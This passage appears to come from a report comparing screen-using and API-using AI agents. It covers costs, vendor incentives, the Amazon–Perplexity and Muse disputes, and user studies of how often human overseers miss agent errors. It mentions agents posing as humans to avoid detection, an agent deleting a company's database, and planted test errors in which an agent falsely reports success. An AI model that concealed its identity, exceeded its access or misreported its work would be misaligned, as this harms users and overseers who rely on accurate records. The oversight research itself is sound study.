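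Failures can easily outweigh both. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the best screen agent's pass rate was 10.9 percentage points higher than that of the command-line agent with its original commands. If fixing each failure took $20 of staff time, the difference would cost $2.18 per task, enough to cancel the entire saving in Reflex's example. The $20 applies only if somebody notices the failure. A company should therefore find out whether an interface covers its tasks before it worries about token costs.

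The calculation also assumes that the company can build the interface. Reflex recommends APIs for a company's own internal tools and accepts that screen agents remain the right choice for software the company does not control. Dana's shop could add an operation to its own order system but not to the courier's website.

Agents are therefore most likely to leave the screen for frequent, standardised jobs in software that their company controls, such as the shop's duplicate orders. Rare and unusual jobs will probably stay on the screen for longer, because no one would recover the cost of building an interface for them. So overseers could stop seeing most of an agent's actions while still being able to watch most of the kinds of work it does.

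## Whether software companies gain by opening machine interfaces

Dana's shop would save money if her agent could call an API run by the courier, but the courier decides whether to offer one. The courier would also have to pay to build it, while the shop would get most of the savings in tokens and staff time. A software company's decision to open a machine interface therefore depends largely on how agents affect its own income.

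### How agents affect four kinds of income

Many business software companies charge per user. Suppose the shop's order software costs $100 a month for each of the 20 support workers, or $2,000 in total. If agents take over three-quarters of the work and the shop keeps five workers, the software company will receive only $500 a month, although its software may be processing as many orders as before.

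The company can't prevent this by withholding an API. An agent that clicks through the order page under Dana's login replaces her colleagues just as well as one that uses an API. Without an API the agent is slower and more expensive, but this protects the company less now that agents are better at using screens.

A company that charges for each operation earns more when agents do more. At ten cents an operation, the maker of the order software would need 15,000 operations a month, or about 500 a day, to recover the lost 1,500 dollars. It would want agents to use the API because it can easily count and bill their work there.

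Charging for every call could make the work harder to oversee, though. Trial runs and commands that read an application's state help catch mistakes, but if each one costs ten cents, the shop has a reason to skip them. The company could avoid this by charging only for calls that change something.

A marketplace that takes a commission on each sale earns it whether or not anyone opens the page. An agent might even make purchases that a customer would not otherwise have made. But it can also compare many shops in seconds, and it is unlikely to buy on impulse. The agent's maker may also want a share of the sale. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse can skip ads yet still shape Instagram ads, MBI argues*, asks whether merchants' fees alone could fund Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. A shop could end up paying such fees for customers who used to come to it directly.

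Companies that depend on advertising have the most to lose, because advertisers pay to reach people. Amazon's advertising brought in 78 billion dollars over its latest twelve reported months, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026). If this income fell in proportion to the shopping people do themselves, every 1% of shopping that moved to agents would cost Amazon about 780 million dollars a year. *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026) describes the same threat to Walmart.

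| Source of income | If the agent uses an API | If the agent uses the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Licences per person | Falls if the customer needs fewer staff | Falls in the same way |
| Fees per use | Rises with the agent's work | May be lost if the company can't meter the page |
| Sales commissions | Continues if the agent buys there | Continues if the agent buys there |
| Advertising | Falls, because nobody sees the page | Falls, because the ads reach only the agent |

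Whether agents use screens or an API makes a large difference only to revenue from per-use fees. Revenue from licences and advertising depends on how many people use the software, so a company that wants to protect it has to keep agents off its pages as well as out of its API.

### Salesforce opens its platform

Salesforce sells software that companies use to manage sales and customer service, so it has a lot to lose if its customers need fewer staff. PPC Land (2026) notes that by April 2026 a leading software stock fund had fallen roughly 28% from its peak the previous September, amid fears that AI would reduce software companies' income.

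On 15 April 2026, Salesforce announced Headless 360, named after the developers' term for software that works without its own screen. A month earlier, co-founder Parker Harris had asked, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" Salesforce said everything on its platform was now an API, an MCP tool or a command-line command, but later in the same announcement it more cautiously promised "the capabilities your agents need most".

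The first release included more than 60 MCP tools and over 30 "skills", which are packaged instructions for coding agents. Salesforce promised these agents complete, live access to a customer's data, workflows and business rules. It named Cursor as one of them, and Cursor later deleted PocketOS's database. Salesforce offered three kinds of interface partly because it did not know which would last. PPC Land quotes Jayesh Govindarjan, an executive vice-president, as being "not at all sure" that MCP would remain the standard.

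Salesforce is also changing how it charges for Agentforce, its product for building and running agents, from a price per person to a price based on use. Salesforce can then earn more as agents do more, which makes it easier for the company to welcome them. However, neither of its two announcements about Headless 360 includes a price for calls from another company's agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT. In the second, Salesforce warns that pricing and packaging may change, so customers that move their agents to the new interfaces cannot be sure what they will pay later.

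In that second announcement, on 19 August, Salesforce (2026) said its Data 360 MCP server gives agents access to nearly 200 APIs for customer data. Until then, agents had mostly used Headless 360 to look up this data. Now they could also transform it, create groups of customers to target and start marketing campaigns. An overseer has more reason to worry about a mistaken campaign than a mistaken search.

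Another new server, still in open beta, lets agents discover Salesforce's operations as they work, so developers no longer have to list in advance every operation an agent might need. This saves effort, but administrators lose a list they could have used to see what an agent might do, and have to work it out from the agent's permissions instead.

Salesforce's main assurance about control is that agents inherit the permissions, approval chains and other rules a customer has already set up. If this works as described, it avoids the kind of gap Railway had between its dashboard and its API. Salesforce offers no test results to support the claim. Inherited permissions can also be broader than an agent's task requires.

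The company also promises that its Session Tracing records will show what an agent did and why, so that a customer can find the cause of a problem in hours instead of weeks. Before launch, customers can test an agent and score its decisions, for instance on whether it refuses a refund that breaks company policy and explains the alternatives. They can also use Agent Script, a language for specifying which steps must follow fixed rules and which the model may decide.

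Salesforce presents these as tools for agents that customers build on its platform. If a customer connects an outside agent, Salesforce receives the agent's calls, but the agent's commentary normally stays in a trace stored elsewhere. An investigator would then have to match the calls to the trace.

Salesforce's new Experience Layer can still show people an approval card or a small form inside Slack, Microsoft Teams, ChatGPT or Claude. Dana could approve a $38 refund without leaving her chat window. But she would see only what the card's designer chose to include, which might not be the customer's note about her sister.

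Salesforce thinks it can give up the screen without losing its customers. It argues that an agent connected to a plain database would not know that a client had an unresolved complaint and a contract due for renewal in 30 days, or which approvals the legal department required. Salesforce's customers have built up this information and these rules over years, and would find them hard to move. The argument is weaker for companies that attract customers mainly with a convenient page on top of fairly simple data.

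### Why other companies keep their APIs narrow

*Is the AI Revolution Leaving APIs Behind?* (Anthony, 2025) reports a conference talk in which Zdenek Nemec of the software company Superface.ai argued that agents could often work more easily, quickly and cheaply through screens than through APIs. He gave the example of LinkedIn, whose official API had limited functions. A developer could wait several weeks for access to it, whereas an outside service that extracted data from LinkedIn's pages took one minute to connect. He also cited Salesforce, fifteen months before the company announced Headless 360.

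Nemec listed several practical obstacles. Companies may not offer an API to outside developers, or may offer one that covers only a fraction of what users can do on screen. Others have APIs that are old, badly documented, or so complicated that agents struggle to use them. AI models can now do more to fix a bad API, but its owner still has to want to improve it.

Some software owners would prefer not to open machine interfaces, because an API makes it easier for a customer to use one part of a product without the rest, or to combine it with a competitor's. An agent can also put its own chat window between the customer and several products, so the customer hardly notices when one of them changes. Nemec said companies want people to stay in front of their screens, and Anthony thinks this partly explains why so many companies are adding their own AI assistants.

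Anthony adds a less obvious reason, responsibility. If an outside service copies data from a company's pages, the company can say it never intended this. Once the company supplies the same data through an official API, it must ensure that agents' access complies with the law. A company can therefore appear less responsible for agents by leaving them to use the screen, although it has less control over them there.

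A high price for API calls can keep agents on the screen much as a closed API does. In Reflex's test, the API saved $2.17 in tokens on a job that took eight calls. A fee of 28 cents per call would have cancelled the saving. If tokens cost a tenth as much, a fee of three cents per call would cancel it. Customers may still pay more for speed, but as models get cheaper, even small fees could push agents back to the screen.

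Some companies also face pressure to open their interfaces. Nemec expected companies' purchasing agents to check warehouses and stock and then place orders. A supplier whose prices and stock are hard for agents to read could lose these orders to a competitor. The supplier also has much less reason than Amazon to care whether a person sees its page, since it earns its money from selling goods.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

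Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its store. It uses robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid, but agents can ignore the file, as Digiday explains. Amazon therefore also uses software on its servers to detect and reject AI visitors, according to EMARKETER, and has cut off Google's shopping agent, Project Mariner.

EMARKETER reports that Shopify has also added an instruction for bots not to buy things on users' behalf. Shops that use Shopify's software can still connect their own agents to its API. The two policies are compatible because the shops pay Shopify, unlike the shoppers' agents.

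Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is over Comet, a browser whose assistant can browse and buy things in a user's password-protected Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a line of text sent to websites) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

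In an October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) argued that agents should identify themselves so that a service can monitor them and restrict harmful conduct. It accused Perplexity of taking steps to hide what its assistant was doing.

Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

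The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how the law applies to agents. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court regarded Perplexity's assistant as a tool that customers had used to access Amazon from their own computers, and concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

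The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts before it. In a footnote, it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments added to McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks how that affects Perplexity's users, since Amazon might be able to make claims against them instead.

Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Comet could therefore keep shopping on Amazon while the case continued. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relied on contract law instead of the law against hacking.

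### Amazon blocks Muse

By then, Amazon had also begun to block Muse. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from the service, and people who sent Muse to the store now saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should be open with restaurants and respect their decisions on whether to take part. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said that it keeps these details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

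The ruling about Comet may not help Meta much. The court's reasoning depended on customers using their own computers, but Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. A court might therefore decide that Meta, rather than the customer, is accessing the store.

Amazon may be genuinely concerned about security, but it also has a large commercial interest in blocking shopping agents. It complained that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) suggests that advertising, about a tenth of the company's revenue, may be one of its main motives. Amazon's chief executive also criticises the quality of such agents (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*).

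In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents and on how to share the money. By late November, Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to the block. Radar Digital reports that the main obstacles were advertising and the treatment of search results. If the two companies agree, agents may get access to Amazon on terms that smaller agent makers can't obtain.

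### Agents that present themselves as people

Tom Loosemore, who writes about how services should respond to personal agents, first imagined that a service would begin by detecting an agent when it arrived. In *APIs so good, AI Agents prefer them* (Loosemore, 2026), he says he is now "sadly reconciled" to an arms race between services and agents that hide what they are. He thinks Muse tries quite hard to pass as a human.

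Amazon's policy helps explain why agents don't identify themselves, since one that does may gain nothing and lose access to the store. Perplexity faced this choice with the user-agent string, which Amazon could have used either to monitor the assistant or to block it. Standards for identifying agents won't solve this by themselves if agents that identify themselves are treated worse than those that don't.

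Loosemore is trying to reverse the incentive with WhenIsBins.com, his experimental website about rubbish collection. The site invites agents to ask their users whether the council collected their bins. If it didn't, the agent can offer to report the missed collection to the council. These features are available only through the API. Because Loosemore can assume that API callers aren't people, he can require a digital signature or other proof of identity that would annoy human visitors.

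He admits he has no idea whether this will work. Agents might use the API to report missed bins and continue to pose as people everywhere else. A service also has to offer something users want enough to have their agents identify themselves, and a company that depends on advertising may not want to offer agents anything. But the approach suits public bodies and others that gain when people finish a task quickly.

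WebMCP, the proposal behind ChatGPT's site tools, could give website owners a compromise. Because the agent works on a page the user has open, the user might still see the recommendations and advertisements there. The site could also log the agent's calls separately from clicks, which would help it distinguish the agent's work from the user's under the same login. But WebMCP is still only a proposal, and it can't stop agents from clicking on anything the owner leaves out. The user also keeps sight of the page only if the agent works in the user's own browser, not on a remote computer.

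Amazon has shown that a large company can recognise at least some agents that do not identify themselves, since Muse's users saw Amazon's message. Muse may be easier to detect than Comet because its traffic comes from Meta's cloud. But detecting an agent does not give Amazon a record of what the customer asked for. If Muse gets past the block and buys the wrong item, Amazon has an order under the customer's account, and the customer has a chat that looks like a text-message thread. Meta is the only company that can connect the customer's instruction to the clicks.

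Smaller companies will probably find detection harder. If Dana's agent stopped the wrong parcel on the courier's website, the courier could not tell whether she or her agent had made the mistake. If agents at thirty other shops made the same error that week, the errors would look like customers' carelessness, and the courier might never learn that a confusing label on its page had misled the agents.

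## Whether people catch more errors from a screen or from a written record

An overseer with a live view of the screen and a full record of the agent's calls can still miss a mistake, and researchers have started to measure how often people catch them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the choice between screen and record. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool that shows a live browser beside a text trace. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before.

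### A live browser beside a text trace

The text side of Magentic-UI lists the agent's plan, each action, short summaries of groups of actions and a final answer. The other side shows the browser while the agent works, and keeps screenshots. Clicking an action in the text brings up the matching screenshot.

In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the work of both the person and the agent. The table excludes attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults.

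| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The one participant who failed the pizza task had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

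The correct information was on the screen, right beside the wrong text. This favours the screen, but it is only weak evidence against machine-native interfaces. The agent ordered by clicking, and the log described those clicks but included no record from the restaurant. If the agent had used an API, the restaurant's reply might have listed the two items, and the participant could have read the correct information there.

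The aquarium errors were harder to see on any display. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants spotted this. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

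Many participants checked mainly the final result. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, and more of them preferred the visual parts of the display. But the study did not measure whether those who relied on screenshots caught more errors than those who relied on text.

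### Three ways to shorten a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tried three summaries of the trace. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was right. Eight of them had also taken part in the first study.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that nobody wanted guest passes for a museum. The full trace was always available.

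| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made this mistake easy, because an agent can visit sensible pages in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number. A list of well-named API calls could have the same effect. Dana would also find the customer's orders, cancel one and refund it, so the list could look right even if the agent had cancelled the wrong order.

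A serious weakness of the comparison is that each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also spent the longest with the specification and went back to the full trace most often when using it, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Some participants ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full trace ranked best on average, even though it was the least popular overall.

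### Faster checking, but no more errors caught

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the specification. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with one modelled on the original Magentic-UI. Half the answers were wrong.

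| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy improved from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements were right answers that people no longer rejected.

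With so few participants, the accuracy results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The time saved on wrong answers could also be due to chance. The evidence for a rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly stronger. Misplaced confidence may have risen because the new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had apparently met. The researchers had prepared these ticks by hand from the trace, so readers also saw a tick if the trace wrongly described a step as complete.

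The study compared two written records, each with screenshots but neither with the live browser, so it cannot show what people lose without a live screen. Participants could also visit the websites themselves, and many redid the task. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday use, so 13 out of 24 may be better than people would manage at work.

### Checks that could not reveal the fault

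A person overseeing a coding agent can read everything the agent has produced and test it as often as they like. This removes most problems with access to the record, but people still miss many errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

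Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In one task, the agent had to combine a customer's charges into a balance, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed it 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the hardest defect.

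Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each case:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop is between checking something and checking something relevant. In 23 cases, people only did general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to review its own work. In five, they produced the evidence they needed but misread it. A longer record would have given these people more to read without showing them what to look for.

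Participants usually did not realise they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left one in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming knowledge helped, as beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience of using agents made no measurable difference.

The study is also relevant to products that check whether a user is paying attention. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but their eye movements did not reliably distinguish those who fixed a defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, possibly because they were reading or thinking. OpenAI's watch mode for Operator paused the task when the user became inactive, but a user who seems inactive may be reading carefully, and one who keeps clicking may not be evaluating anything.

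An obvious failure made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is no more than a hint. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another small study, in which four software engineers became less engaged over the course of a task.

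The researchers planted the defects in short exercises, and participants had little at stake. Someone responsible for a live shop might check more carefully, or might have less time to do it.

### Finding facts in a trace

Better design can make a record much quicker to use. AgentGUI, a program for supervising several agents at once, displays a trace in several forms, including a feed of activities, a timeline and a list of terminal commands. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared it with the standard dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

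Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they took with the dashboard. They also answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. Both displays offered the same categories of information, so the difference came from how they arranged it.

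These questions had definite answers, and participants received guidance on where to look. An overseer who suspects nothing has to think of the question first. A better display would help Dana find out faster which order the agent had refunded, but it would not prompt her to ask whether the customer had meant to order twice. The study also does not help us choose between screens and calls, since people read a written trace in both displays.

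*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's steps as an interactive diagram. People understood what the agent had done and diagnosed errors better with VibeTrace than with conventional logs. Before building it, the researchers interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the summaries that agents write about their own work and wanted to see actions and results they could verify.

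### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested people who watched a screen. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users, such as a box that is already ticked to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people completed tasks on eight of the sites themselves and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight.

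The supervisors saw a recording of Operator's screen next to its plan in text. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent. Compared with people working alone, they avoided the manipulation more often on ten sites and less often on two. On the other four, everyone in both groups avoided it.

It would be easy to give the supervisors too much credit for this. When Operator worked without a supervisor in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations by itself. On the other five sites, it stopped to ask the user. These five say more about what supervisors contributed:

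| Manipulation | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance against the user's interest | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people. The apparent decline on registration, for instance, is from four people out of ten to three out of twelve. Still, supervisors often did well when the agent drew their attention to a decision, and poorly when the page hid the information they needed to make it.

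Supervision also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and two looked only at the tab it had opened. One admitted they had not seen the other products. People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised, compared with 59% when they did the task themselves.

This weakens one of the better arguments for screens. The note about the customer's sister may be on the order page, but Dana may not read it if she follows the pointer to the cancel button, as these supervisors followed Operator. She might have been more likely to see it when she handled the order herself.

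Text beside the screen did not solve the problem, and an overseer who has both can end up following neither properly. Eight people said they often missed actions while switching between the two panels, and thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

However, supervisors did notice some things the agent failed to do. They often stopped a task when Operator behaved unexpectedly, for instance by not scrolling through the terms and conditions. A person who knows how the task normally goes can spot such an omission on a screen. A list of calls has no entry for the missing step, so the reader has to remember that there should be one.

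The recordings kept conditions equal for everyone, but participants could not take over the browser. Each site also had only one manipulation, and real shops may combine several.

### How developers check agents at work

People at work decide how much checking to do, whereas participants in laboratory studies are asked to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time, and most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Some noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a task took unusually long.

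Most of their checking came afterwards, and they had developed four shortcuts for it:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done;
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
- skimming the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd;
- trusting the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The first two match mistakes people made in the experiments. Magentic-UI's users accepted wrong answers because the plan was reasonable, and programmers left silent defects in place because the checks passed. One developer told the interviewers, "I don't care what it does in between." Another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked.

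The shortcuts are partly a sensible response to more output than anyone can read. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could often judge the result without watching the agent work. Skipping that step would be riskier with the longer tasks agents now take on. Each correction they requested also added work, because the agent might change other parts of the code and they felt obliged to review everything again.

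All 17 developers used agents regularly, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews can show that people use such shortcuts, but not how many errors they miss when they do.

### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people try four ways of sharing work with an agent on live websites. The four ways differed in how much the user delegated and how closely the user stayed involved.

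Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not as reliably help people stop the problematic actions that agents took in plain view. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that the moment called for their judgement.

This counts against relying on visibility alone, since the actions were already on the screen. It also suggests agreeing on a plan beforehand, which does not depend on the interface. Dana and her agent could agree that it will read the notes on both orders and cancel only an exact duplicate, whether it uses the page or the API. But the developers' shortcut suggests that people who have approved a plan may assume the agent followed it.

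*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines oversight through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the report, oversight requires knowing what the system can do, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time. A screen or a trace mainly helps people observe. Passi also co-wrote the study of the 17 developers and the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh on how agents erode their overseers' skills, so the three works are not independent.

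### An experiment that would compare screen and API

None of these studies had the same reviewers check the same task done once through a screen and once through an API, and no other published study appears to have done so. Claims that people catch more errors with one than with the other are therefore inferences from partial evidence.

An experiment could settle much of this with a test copy of Dana's shop. The order page and the API would need to offer the same operations, so that a command missing from one could not distort the result. Researchers would script each run in two versions, one with clicks and one with calls, and both would contain the same error and end in the same state.

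They should also separate the agent's route from what the reviewer sees. Software can display the effects of API calls by reloading the order page after each one, and a reviewer can read a list of clicks without watching the session. That gives four conditions:

| | Reviewers watch the order page | Reviewers read a record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the screen | A recording of the session | Clicks and typed text, with screenshots |
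| Agent uses the API | The same page, reloading after each call | Calls with their inputs and results |

If reviewers did well whenever they watched the page, even when the agent had used the API, companies could move agents to APIs and keep a visual display for overseers. If reviewers did best with the list of calls, there would be a case for giving structured records to ordinary users as well as to administrators and software. If all four conditions produced similar results, the effort would be better spent on permissions, delays and training.

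The choice of errors could easily decide the outcome, so the set should include some that favour each display:

| Planted error | Evidence on the order page | Evidence in the list of calls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels another customer's order | The customer's name | The order number, if the reviewer knows the right one |
| The agent refunds 83 dollars instead of 38 | The refund form, near the order total | The `amount` field |
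| The agent ignores a note that the second order is a gift | The note near the cancel button | None, unless the agent fetched the note |
| The cancelled items don't go back into stock | A small unticked box | `restock=false` |
| The agent handles three of four duplicates | The fourth order, further down the page | A search result with four orders, then three cancellations |
| The cancellation fails, but the agent reports success | The order's status | The error from the shop |

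Half the runs should contain no error, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Every run should end with an equally confident message from the agent.

Reviewers would say whether the run was correct, how confident they were, and where it went wrong if it did. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a study of how to score agents on web tasks, reviewers looked for the "first consequential error", the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of success. Asking for this error would distinguish people who found the problem from people who guessed. Researchers should then let reviewers repair the order and check whether the repair worked.

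The participants should include customer support staff and administrators. The existing studies relied heavily on programmers and employees of technology firms, who may find a list of calls easier to read than Dana would.

The experiment would also need to be larger than its predecessors. Suppose that people catch 55% of errors with one display and 70% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of faulty runs that people review in each condition should be about:

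7.84 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.15² = 159

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. If each reviewer saw 24 runs, 12 of them faulty, with three faulty runs in each condition, 54 reviewers would be enough. At four minutes a run, each reviewer would need 96 minutes. The formula gives only a rough guide because it treats all judgements as independent, and judgements by the same reviewer are not. The controlled comparison with Magentic-UI had 24 wrong answers for each display.

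Even 54 reviewers would produce only 27 judgements of each kind of error in each condition. That could be enough to detect a very large difference, for instance if most people saw the gift note on the page and hardly anyone thought of it when reading the calls. Detecting smaller differences between kinds of error would require more people.

Live supervision needs a separate test, in which another group of reviewers watches the same runs at their natural speed and can press a stop button. The main measure would be how many harmful actions the reviewers stop before they take effect. Reviewers would probably stop more on the screen, because an API call can finish before anyone has read it. The test should include a version in which the shop waits a minute before carrying out each API call. If reviewers then stopped as many harmful actions as they did on the screen, the screen's advantage would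 have come more from the extra time than from the view of the page.

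## Whether machine-side records are complete and truthful

In the experiment described above, reviewers would read a list of every call, but overseers at work can't count on having one. An agent may make most of its calls inside a program that prints a single line, then write a report that leaves out or misstates what it did. The service may log the action under the name of someone who knew nothing about it. Even when a record is complete and correct, months can pass before anyone reads it.

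### Calls inside a program

When an agent makes its calls one at a time, every result passes through the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post from November 2025, gives the example of an agent that downloads the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attaches it to a record in Salesforce. The model reads the transcript, then has to write it out again as an input to the next call, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. An agent connected to thousands of tools may also have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reads the user's request.

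Anthropic suggests letting the agent write a short program instead. The program fetches the transcript and passes it straight to Salesforce, and the model sees only what the program prints or returns. The agent can also look up tool descriptions as needed, which in Anthropic's example cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. Cloudflare, a web hosting and security company, had published a similar method five weeks earlier in Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, which argues that models are better at writing code than at making tool calls because their training data contains far more code.

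The savings were smaller in a measured comparison, but still large. In *Code execution with MCP*, a test by the analyst firm AIMultiple, input tokens fell from 771,000 to 165,000. Output tokens rose by a factor of 2.2 because the model had to write the code and explain it. At the prices used earlier for the shop's API ($3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens), the bill would fall from about $2.40 to about $0.65.

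Saving tokens this way also shortens the trace. A harness usually builds the trace from what goes into the model and what comes out, so data that bypasses the model is missing from the trace as well. Suppose Dana's agent deals with the day's duplicate orders by running this program:

```
for first, second in duplicate_orders(today):
    if not second.shipped:
        cancel_order(second.number)
        refund_payment(second.number, second.total)
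print("Finished")
```

Dana could work out from these five lines and the word "Finished" what the agent meant to do with any duplicate that had not shipped. She could not tell how many orders it had cancelled or whose they were. She also couldn't tell whether the shop had rejected any of the refunds, since the program ignores the shop's replies.

A program is in one respect easier to review than the calls it replaces. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, describes such code as "a compact plan". A developer reading the five lines might ask why nothing checks the notes on the orders, but would be less likely to think of that while reading 400 separate calls. mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a comment on Anthropic's post, proposes reviewing new programs, then letting agents use the approved ones freely within set limits. This would suit a daily job, such as handling duplicate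 orders. For programs that an agent runs only once, it would bring back the approval prompts that Claude Code's users accept 97% of the time.

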